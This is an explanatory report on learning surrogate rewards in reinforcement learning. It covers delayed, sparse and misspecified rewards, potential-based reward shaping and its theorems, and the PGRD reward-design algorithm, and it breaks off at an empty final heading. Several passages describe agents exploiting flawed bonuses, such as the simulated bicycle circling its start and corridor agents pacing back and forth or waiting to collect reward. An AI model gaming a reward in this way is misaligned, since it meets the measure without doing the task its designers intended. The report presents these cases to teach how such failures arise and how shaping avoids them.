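# Learning surrogate rewards for delayed, sparse and misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning

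## Why late, rare and wrong rewards make learning hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a factory or a conversation, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and to adjust large language models after their initial training.

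In all of these uses, somebody has to supply the reward, and the reward that defines a task (the task reward) is often hard to learn from. It may arrive long after the action that earned it, arrive rarely, or measure something other than what the designer wanted. Many methods therefore train the agent on a surrogate reward, which is any reward computed for training that differs from the task reward as delivered. This report is mainly about methods that build the surrogate reward from the agent's own experience.

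### An agent in a corridor

In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, a key lies in cell 2, and cell 10 holds a locked door. At each step the agent can move left, move right or try to pick something up. The episode (one run through the task) ends when the agent enters cell 10. If the agent has the key, the door opens and it receives a reward of 1; otherwise it receives nothing. The shortest successful run takes eleven actions: two moves right, the pick-up, and eight more moves right.

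The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A state in the corridor therefore has to include both the agent's cell and whether it holds the key, since the cell alone does not determine what happens at the door.

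The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current practice it is usually a neural network. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the return on the shortest run is 1 from the last move, about 0.92 from the pick-up and about 0.90 from the first move. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

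A value function estimates that expected return. The value of a state, v(s), is the current policy's average return from that state. The value of an action, q(s,a), is the average return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The difference, q(s,a) − v(s), is the action's advantage. Suppose an agent standing on the key picks it up half the time and walks past it otherwise, then always walks to the right. Picking up the key is worth 0.92 and walking past is worth 0, so the state is worth 0.46. Picking up the key therefore has an advantage of +0.46, and walking past has an advantage of −0.46. Every later move has an advantage of zero, because the agent would have made it anyway. If the advantage can be computed, it assigns all the credit to picking up the key.

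### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises expected return. The simplest version is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, state as follows:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here J is the expected return and E is an average over episodes. The agent plays an episode and records the return that followed each action. The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely in that state. The algorithm multiplies this term by the return, adds up the results and takes a small step in the direction of the sum. The larger the return that followed an action, the more the algorithm favors that action, and a return of zero adds nothing to the update.

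On a successful run through the corridor, all eleven actions get a weight between 0.90 and 1. The pick-up decided the outcome, yet it gets slightly less weight than the last step to the door. If the agent had wasted steps on the way, the update would have strengthened those too. Only averaging over many episodes separates the pick-up from the wasted steps, because every successful run contains the pick-up and only some contain wasted steps.

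*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that subtracting a baseline from the return usually makes the gradient less noisy, and leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the action. With the state's value as the baseline, the weight on each action becomes its advantage. An agent that learns a value function for this purpose is called an actor-critic agent, and the value function is its critic. But the advantage is only as accurate as the estimates for all the actions available in the state, and the critic has to learn those estimates from the same late or rare rewards as the policy.

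### Delay, sparsity and misspecification

A delayed reward raises the question of which action caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Move the door to cell 1,000 and the return from the pick-up falls to about 0.00004, so discounting alone nearly erases the one action that mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for causation, which favours the steps next to the door. (What this does to particular value estimators belongs with the methods that move delayed rewards back.)

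Unrelated rewards that arrive during a delay also make learning harder. Experiments often show this with a larger version of the corridor, the key-to-door task, in which the agent collects apples for separate rewards in a room between the key and the door. In the version in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent spends 15 steps in the key room and 60 in the apple room, then earns a reward of 5 at the door if it took the key. An agent without the paper's additional learned signal never learned to pick up the key consistently. The 60-step delay is short, but the apple rewards are added to the return that follows the pick-up and obscure the key's effect on it. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) tested this by comparing a fixed number of apples with a variable number that had the same average. In both cases, large apple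 rewards slowed learning about the key while the agent was still learning to collect the apples. The disruption was much worse when the number of apples kept varying after the agent had learned to collect them.

Sparsity is a different fault from delay, although the literature often conflates them. A reward is sparse when the agent rarely finds it. Suppose the designer cuts off every episode after eleven actions. Exactly one sequence then succeeds, and an agent that chooses among its three actions at random finds it on average once in 177,147 episodes. Until then, every return is zero, so every REINFORCE update is zero and the agent learns nothing from its failures. A reward can also be sparse without being delayed. If the door is right next to the start and has a keypad with a thousand possible codes, the right code earns the reward immediately, but the agent rarely guesses it. Conversely,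 if the agent picks up the key by chance in half its episodes and then walks to the door, the reward is delayed but common.

Pignatelli and colleagues make the distinction precise with a measure from information theory. For a given policy, they compare the distribution of returns from a state with the distribution once the action is also known, and take the average divergence between the two. The environment is sparse if this average is small even for the policy that maximizes it, which means that knowing the action hardly improves a prediction of the return. They also use the key and the door to separate exploration, which has to find a first success by chance, from credit assignment, which has to learn from it. How many successes an ordinary algorithm needs before it starts to improve is an open question, and several standard algorithms do badly with a handful of isolated ones.

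A reward is misspecified if maximising it produces behaviour the designer does not want. Suppose the designer of the corridor, hoping to speed up the first success, gives a reward of 0.1 for every move to the right and no penalty for moves to the left. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, fetching the key and opening the door gives a return of about 1.9, while stepping right and left forever gives about 5.0. This reward is neither late nor rare, and a better learning algorithm would only learn to step back and forth sooner.

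The example also shows that making a reward less sparse can make it misspecified. Patel and colleagues measured a milder form of this trade-off. Their simulated agent made 13 decisions per episode and earned a reward if at least n of them were right. Lowering n sped up early learning but reduced final accuracy, because a lower threshold also rewards some wrong decisions. They then trained agents on a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent wins by dodging projectiles for a set time. Agents trained with four lives learned faster at first, but agents trained with one life overtook them when both groups were tested with one life.

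### How much rarity and delay cost

These examples do not show whether delay or sparsity harms learning more. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) varied the two separately in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They use "spatial sparsity" for the rarity of good actions and "temporal sparsity" for reward that depends on a whole sequence of actions, which is close to what this report calls delay.

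In the model, an agent pursues a target in a space of D dimensions. An episode lasts a time T, divided into M steps of length Δt. The agent chooses a velocity uₜ at each step and finishes at the point x, the sum of its movements. Its return is

G = −(α/2) Σₜ ‖uₜ‖² Δt + g (κ/2π)^(D/2) exp(−(κ/2) ‖x − f‖²)

where f is the target's final position. The first term is a small charge for effort. The second is a bump of reward around the target with a width of about 1/√κ, so a large κ means a small target. Only the endpoint matters for this term. The policy adds random noise of a fixed size to each velocity and learns the average velocity for each step by REINFORCE.

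Take the simplest case, in which the target does not move from episode to episode. Vastola and Rajan show that learning depends on E = β‖b − f‖², where b is the agent's average endpoint and 1/√β is the effective width of the target, which exploration noise makes larger than the real one. If effort costs almost nothing, E shrinks at a rate proportional to

E · exp(−E/2)

When the agent already finishes near the target, the exponential is close to 1 and the error dies away quickly. When it finishes far away, the exponential is tiny, because the agent almost never hits the target and has almost nothing to learn from. For a large initial distance d, the learning time is approximately

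(1/(ηgβ²)) · (2π/β)^(D/2) · exp(βd²/2) / d²

with η the learning rate. A modest increase in d therefore multiplies the learning time. Since d² typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the time is exponential in D as well. If the agent starts at a typical distance of two effective target widths along each dimension (with β = 1), the formula gives a factor of about 18 for every dimension added, apart from a mild correction.

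The number of steps M does not appear in the formula. In one- and two-dimensional simulations with 500 random seeds, learning time did not change noticeably as M grew. Reward at the end of the episode has a milder effect. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked path, since only the sum of its movements counts, and then straightens the path to save effort. The second phase is slower than the first, especially when the penalty for effort is small, but the remaining error shrinks exponentially for any number of steps.

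This result does not show that delay is harmless. The model is linear and open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to its whole sequence of velocities without seeing their effects, and each step has its own separate parameters. Vastola and Rajan acknowledge these limits and do not claim that the result holds in all environments. The derivation also makes three other assumptions. First, the initial distance to the target stays the same as M grows. Second, the learning rate is multiplied by M; without that, learning time would grow in proportion to M, which is still far slower than exponential growth. Third, the analysis takes a limit of very many episodes and very small updates, which removes all randomness in the gradient, including the noise that slowed learning in the apple experiments.

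Patel and colleagues also exactly solved a model in which the number of steps matters a great deal. Their agent makes T yes-or-no decisions and receives a reward only if all of them are right. If P is the probability of getting a single decision right, the learning signal scales as P^(T−1). An untrained agent has P = ½, so with 12 decisions the factor is 1 in 2,048. As T increases, the agent goes longer at the start of training without visible progress. This model is artificial too, since decisions do not affect what the agent sees next.

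The two results are consistent because the steps combine differently in each task. The pursuing agent's steps add up, so an error in one can cancel an error in another, and extra steps do not make the target harder to hit. For Patel's agent, the chances of getting each step right are multiplied together, so every extra step makes success rarer. The same is true of the corridor with an eleven-action limit. On this evidence, a long task becomes exponentially slow to learn when its length makes success rare, while length alone slows learning much less.

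In principle, learning time need not grow exponentially with the distance to the target. Vastola and Rajan derive an exploration schedule under which it grows with the cube of the initial distance, although a factor exponential in D remains. The schedule concentrates the noise along the line from the agent's current endpoint to the target. An agent that knew that line would have little left to learn, so the schedule is more useful as a benchmark than as a practical method. Vastola and Rajan also found that when the target varies a lot between episodes, learning can widen the agent's search in a similar way without any schedule.

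### Adding, replacing and redistributing

Methods for using a surrogate reward in training differ in what happens to the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) sorts them into classes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and describes the class names as his own rather than standard terms.

The designer can add a bonus F to the task reward R and train the agent on R + F. In the corridor, F might be an extra 0.1 for picking up the key. The designer still judges the agent by R. Many papers call such a bonus an intrinsic reward. A common example is a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

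The designer can also replace the task reward with another reward, for example by training a language model on the scores of a second model fitted to human preferences. Replacement is the natural choice when no usable task reward exists, but if the substitute is wrong, nothing in the training signal corrects the agent. Bahrpeyma notes that the standard theorems on harmless bonuses do not apply to replacement unless someone proves a separate link between the substitute and the original task.

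Redistribution keeps the episode's total reward and changes when the agent receives it. After a successful run through the corridor, an algorithm could assign 0.9 to the pick-up and 0.01 to each of the other ten actions. The total is still 1, but most of it now goes to the action that decided the outcome. Bahrpeyma groups redistribution with relabelling, which changes the goal, so an agent that ended in cell 6 gets credit as if cell 6 had been its destination. Relabelling can change the total reward. Another class of methods leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts another part of learning, such as how the agent selects actions or estimates the gradient.

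Which method to use depends on what is wrong with the reward. Redistributing the return works well when rewards are delayed, but it cannot help an agent that has never opened the door, because dividing a return of zero among eleven steps gives each step zero. A bonus can give that agent something to learn from before its first success, but it may also reward the agent for moving back and forth.

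## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

The standard example of a bonus that teaches an agent the wrong behaviour comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

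The bonus for moving right in the earlier corridor had the same fault. A shorter corridor with no key or door is simple enough to test a remedy by hand. The agent starts three steps from a goal worth 1, the episode ends at the goal, and γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses plus 0.81 for the goal itself, or 3.52. Stepping forward and back forever earns more, because the agent collects a bonus on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26.

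*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a one-sided bonus of this kind in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world navigation tasks. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers call the practice of adding rewards to guide learning reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures like the bicycle's to the form of the bonus and proposed a safe one. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

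F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The three steps to the goal earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and stepping back to the start from the next cell earns −0.7. With discounting, the bonuses on the direct path add up to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.0. Pacing back and forth forever earns 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, −0.7 and so on, which also adds up to 3.0 after discounting. The direct path is therefore worth 3.81 in total and pacing 3.00, and the difference of 0.81 is the same as it would be without the bonuses.

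The totals agree because almost every potential enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives in a state and once when it leaves. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

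γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the path never ends and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, and it is zero if the path ends in a state whose potential is zero. In both cases shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same. Since the terms cancel on each path separately, the argument also covers agents that see only part of the state, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar note.

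Loops can still earn a bonus. In the corridor, each pair of steps forward and back earns 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. Looping brings no advantage, but Bahrpeyma stresses that this is only because every other course of action ends up with the same total bonus.

Applied from any later state, the argument gives q′(s,a) = q(s,a) − Φ(s), where q′ is the value of an action with shaping. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions' advantages stay the same. Klassen points out that if Φ were the optimal value function, every state's optimal value would become zero. Each inferior action would then bring an immediate expected loss, and the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the task, but a potential can approximate them. Ng and colleagues used such a potential in one of their grid worlds, where a move goes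 in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. If a bonus cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. No other form of bonus is therefore safe in every environment, although a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment.

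If the one-sided bonus in the corridor is cut from 1 to 0.2, the direct path is worth 1.35 and pacing is worth 1.05, so the agent should still go to the goal. Halving the value of the goal lowers the direct path to 0.95 but leaves pacing at 1.05, so the same bonus now makes pacing the better choice.

A designer who knows the environment exactly can therefore choose from a wider range of added rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies for a given set of transition probabilities, and potential-based shaping covers only some of them. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a bonus is harmless in tasks that never end if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. Checking this condition requires the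 transition probabilities.

Knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is, may not widen the choice of safe rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that for certain patterns of possible transitions, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition. Another option is to convert the bonus into a potential-based form, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does with novelty bonuses.

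### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For a simple learner, potential-based shaping turns out to be the same thing as a good first guess. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps a table of estimated action values. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and lands in s′, the algorithm changes the entry Q(s,a) by a fraction α of the error

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each entry in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). Give both the same experience, and the shaped learner's error is

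δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The unshaped learner's table already includes the potentials, so its estimates for s′ and s are higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), and its error is the same. Both learners therefore make the same update, their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), and the argument repeats at the next step.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between the action values in a state. Most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest value and taking it except for occasional random moves. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms and to versions with eligibility traces, which are decaying records of recent actions. When the values are stored in a table, he suggests setting their starting values instead of adding shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming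 that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The equivalence explains why a bad potential does no permanent harm to such a learner, since experience eventually overwrites the starting values. It also explains how a sensible-looking potential can slow learning until then. Wiewiora cites earlier results that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal exponential in the size of the task, while high enough values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

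Using minus the distance to the goal as the potential is equivalent to giving the agent low starting values. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also wait. Waiting at the start earns an added reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar show, a negative potential rewards the agent for standing still. If a Q-learner's table starts at zero and it tries waiting first, it will then rate waiting above the actions it has not tried, and will keep waiting until a random action moves it. Waiting forever is still worth only 3.00, against 3.81 for the direct path, so the direct path is still best and the theorem holds.

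### Where the episode ends

The cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of the path, and this term can change the best policy in a task with several endings. Grześ gives an example with two actions that each end the episode. The first earns 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. The second earns nothing and leads to a state with potential 1,000. If the current state has potential zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the second action has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

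Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if only a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Giving all final states the same non-zero potential does not work in general when γ is below 1, because γᵀΦ(s_T) would still depend on how long the episode lasted.

When an episode reaches its time limit, Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the ordinary potential, reasoning that the task itself has not ended. They accept a small leftover term, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential with their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99.

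When the other potentials are negative, a zero potential at the end gives the agent an immediate bonus for ending the episode, even by failing. If a pit next to the start of the corridor ends the episode with no reward, falling in raises the potential from −3 to 0 and earns a bonus of 3.0, while the first step towards the goal earns only 1.2. Over a whole episode the pit is still worse by the usual 0.81, but an untrained agent has not yet learned what the later steps are worth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted this effect for a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to find the one gap in a line of lava. When they based the potential on straight-line distance to the goal, deaths in the lava early in training more than doubled.

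### Potentials that change during learning

So far the potential has been fixed in advance. Many methods instead learn it while the agent trains, and some researchers used to think that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise, provided that the bonus uses the right version of the potential for each state:

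F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the potential when the agent arrived in s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The next bonus subtracts the same Φₖ₊₁(s′) that this one added, so the whole sum again reduces to −Φ₀(s₀). If instead a state's potential rises from 5 to 8 after the agent enters it, and the next bonus subtracts 8, the agent loses 3, before discounting, for passing through that state. A policy that avoids the state then gains an undeserved advantage. Agents that learn from stored experience can make this mistake if they recompute only one of the two terms.

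Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never stop changing. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time it entered a cell, the program drew a new random potential for that cell, between 0 and 50. In another version, the upper limit was the cell's distance from the goal, which tended to pull the agent away from the goal. In both versions the agent still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than an agent without shaping. Shaping with a changing potential is not equivalent to choosing different starting values, because values set at the beginning cannot reflect later changes in the potential.

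*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites this theorem as the reason a potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards worse policies.

Bahrpeyma reads the guarantee more narrowly, as holding for the original task if the potential depends only on time or on information that could form part of the state. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or policy, the bonus for a given move depends on everything the agent has learned so far. The guarantee then applies at most to a much larger problem whose states include the agent's learning history. The bonuses still cancel along each path, but there is no longer a fixed shaped task on the original states whose optimal policy could be compared with that of the original task.

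### Learning speed

These theorems concern the ranking of policies. They don't establish in general how quickly an agent learns or whether it reaches an optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount without changing the optimum. Bahrpeyma found only partial results on the benefits of shaping. In one, Laud and DeJong (2003) show that shaping helps by reducing the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

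The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. If the final potential is zero, the return that REINFORCE uses becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts only as a baseline. On average, it adds nothing to the updates of an agent that almost never succeeds. Q-learning updates its estimates after every step, so the potential can influence the agent from the first move.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that an actor-critic agent's error signal is the same as it would be without shaping if the critic's estimate already equals the unshaped value minus the potential. In an idealised agent of this kind, shaping therefore makes a difference only while the critic is still adjusting to it.

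The experiments used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, and an agent that saw only a small patch of the grid. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference. In a similar task with walls instead of lava, some runs with the shortest-route potential and the smaller patch got stuck in loops and never learned. Adding a constant to the potential, which removes the reward for standing still, did not fix this.

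An agent with too little time, memory or foresight may never behave optimally, whatever bonus is added. For such an agent, the designer may do better to look for the reward that leads it to collect the most task reward, even if that reward changes which behaviour is optimal. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* calls this search the optimal reward problem.

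## Learning a reward bonus for a planning agent by policy gradient

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the optimal reward problem by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find eating, exploring and playing rewarding, because those activities helped their ancestors to reproduce. Similarly, a designer can judge an agent by one reward and give it a different one to maximize.

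Suppose the designer can choose from a family of rewards R(·;θ), one for each setting of the parameters θ. In this section θ belongs to the reward and not to the policy. An agent that acts on R(·;θ) passes through some sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and the designer scores it by the average task reward R_O per step:

U(θ) = lim E[ (1/N) Σₜ R_O(sₜ) ] as N → ∞

The optimal reward is the one whose θ maximises U(θ). Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward cannot do worse than the task reward if the family includes the task reward. A practical search may miss the maximum.

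Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a Q-learning agent that lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The designer counts only meals, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Every reward that led to more meals than the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst, and the most successful penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for longer, but then it ate less. The penalty helps because the agent's life is short; with unlimited time, a Q-learner would learn the value of water without it.

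Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, found that the best reward can change abruptly with the length of the agent's lifetime. His agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish worth 1. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward he found led the agent to eat almost only worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it led the agent to learn to catch fish, which took about 12,000 steps.

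### A reward that makes up for missing memory

Agents can also be limited in what they see, what they remember or how far ahead they plan. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) placed an agent in a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are corridors with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. Eating it earns a task reward of 1, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

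In one experiment, the agent saw the worm only when both were on the same cell. It built a model of the world by counting what followed each of its actions, and planned with that model almost without limit. But the model treated the current observation as the complete state, so the agent could not take into account which corridors it had just found empty.

When the agent acted on the task reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, or about 1,200 in the same time. This was probably because the model predicted that any untried action would do nothing, so planning gave the agent little reason to explore. Returning to where it had last eaten did not help either, because the next worm never appears there.

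The researchers then searched for the best reward of the form

R = w₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same observed state. The best weights they found were w₁ = 0.147 and w₂ = 0.989, so the agent earned most of its reward for doing things it had not done recently. This made it keep exploring the corridors, and it ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent with a model that tracked where it had already looked managed 0.1153.

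An agent that could see the worm and plan far enough would do better to walk straight to it. Sorg and colleagues confirmed in a companion experiment, in which the worm was always visible, that the new reward's benefit depends on the agent's limitation. The reward helped most at intermediate planning depths and not at all once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to foresee eating its next worm from anywhere in the grid.

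### How PGRD adjusts the reward

These searches tried rewards one at a time, which becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), which improves the reward while the agent acts. A planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so the reward's parameters are also parameters of the policy, and a policy-gradient method can adjust them.

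At each step, the algorithm goes through the following operations:

1. **Plan.** The agent has a model T(o′|o,a), which gives the probability of each next observation o′ after action a. It scores every action by looking d steps beyond the immediate one:

   Q⁰(o,a) = R(o,a;θ)

   Qᵈ(o,a) = R(o,a;θ) + γ Σₒ′ T(o′|o,a) max_b Qᵈ⁻¹(o′,b)

2. **Act.** The agent draws an action from a softmax distribution, which favours high scores but gives every action some chance:

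   μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(τQ(b))

   A large τ makes the agent choose the highest-scoring action almost every time.

3. **Observe.** The environment returns the task reward r and the next observation.

4. **Update the trace.** The algorithm keeps an eligibility trace z, with one entry for each reward parameter:

   z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

The gradient is with respect to θ. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier actions fade from the trace, and so how much credit each one gets for a later reward.

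5. **Update the reward.** With a step size α and a small constant λ that keeps the parameters from growing without limit,

   θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

6. **Update the memory.** The agent revises whatever record of the past its reward depends on, such as the time since it last visited each cell.

The planner uses the surrogate reward R, but the update to θ uses only the task reward r. If the surrogate reward makes the agent go in circles without earning any task reward, the updates do not reinforce that behavior. A designer who sets a faulty bonus in advance does not have this protection. Like REINFORCE, however, PGRD needs occasional successes before it can learn anything.

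### The gradient through the planner

The trace needs ∇μ(a)/μ(a), which measures how a small change in each reward parameter would alter the probability of the chosen action. For the softmax, it is

∇μ(a)/μ(a) = τ [ ∇Q(a) − Σ_b μ(b) ∇Q(b) ]

The bracket compares the effect on the chosen action's score with the average effect on all the scores, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each action. The formula in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* omits the weights μ(b), but Sorg includes them in his thesis. PGRD takes this part of the calculation from *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first presented in 2007), which also includes the weights.

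The gradient of Q follows a recursion much like the planning recursion itself:

∇Q⁰(o,a) = ∇R(o,a;θ)

∇Qᵈ(o,a) = ∇R(o,a;θ) + γ Σₒ′ T(o′|o,a) Σ_b π(b|o′) ∇Qᵈ⁻¹(o′,b)

Here π always picks an action with the highest score Qᵈ⁻¹(o′,b). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, then the gradient of R is the list of feature values. Each entry of ∇Qᵈ(o,a) is the discounted total of one feature that the model predicts if the agent takes action a and then follows its plan. The agent can compute these totals while it plans.

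The corridor with the key shows the effect of an update. Let the surrogate reward be the task reward plus a bonus θ for picking up the key. Suppose that θ is 0.1, d = 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 10. In cell 1, moving right has a score of 0.099, because the agent can pick up the key on the following step. The other two actions score zero, so the agent moves right with probability 0.57. Raising θ by one unit would raise the score for moving right by 0.99 and leave the others alone. If the agent moves right, the trace gains

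10 × (0.99 − 0.57 × 0.99) ≈ 4.2

If it moves left, the trace changes by 10 × (0 − 0.57 × 0.99) ≈ −5.7. Suppose instead that it moves right, picks up the key (which adds another 4.2 to the trace) and happens to walk straight to the door. The trace has decayed by then but is still positive, so the task reward of 1 raises θ. The larger bonus makes the agent more likely to fetch the key next time.

### What the convergence theorem covers

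PGRD takes its trace and update rule from OLPOMDP, a policy-gradient algorithm that Bartlett and Baxter published in 2000. The trace gives only an approximate gradient of U(θ), because it gives earlier actions progressively less weight. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011; first published in 2001) describes the trade-off in choosing β. The estimate's bias is proportional to the product of 1 − β and the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the environment, while its variance grows as 1/(1 − β)². The approximation does not have to be precise, since a small enough step improves the average reward whenever the estimated direction is within 90 degrees of the true one.

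The convergence theorem for PGRD states that θ converges, with probability 1, to the set of stable equilibrium points of

dθ/dt = ∇̃U(θ) − λθ

where ∇̃U is the approximate gradient for the chosen β. Such a point usually corresponds to a local optimum of the average task reward, so a better reward may exist elsewhere.

The theorem requires a fixed model, a finite number of states, actions and observations, and a reward whose gradient is bounded. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and λ must be positive. For every θ, the joint long-run behavior of the environment and the agent's memory must not depend on where they started. A trap that the agent can enter but never leave may break this condition.

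The algorithm must also never reach a point where the policy has no gradient. The gradient may not exist when two plans tie for the highest score, because a tiny change in θ may then switch the agent from one plan to the other. Neu and Szepesvári proved that the gradient exists except on a set of parameter values with zero volume, and that the recursion still gives a usable direction at those values.

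The PGRD experiments do not satisfy all of these conditions. They use a constant step size, and they set λ to zero and keep the parameters within fixed limits instead. In two of the four experiments, the agent also learns its model while it acts. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable but does not guarantee those results.

### Planning depth and wrong models

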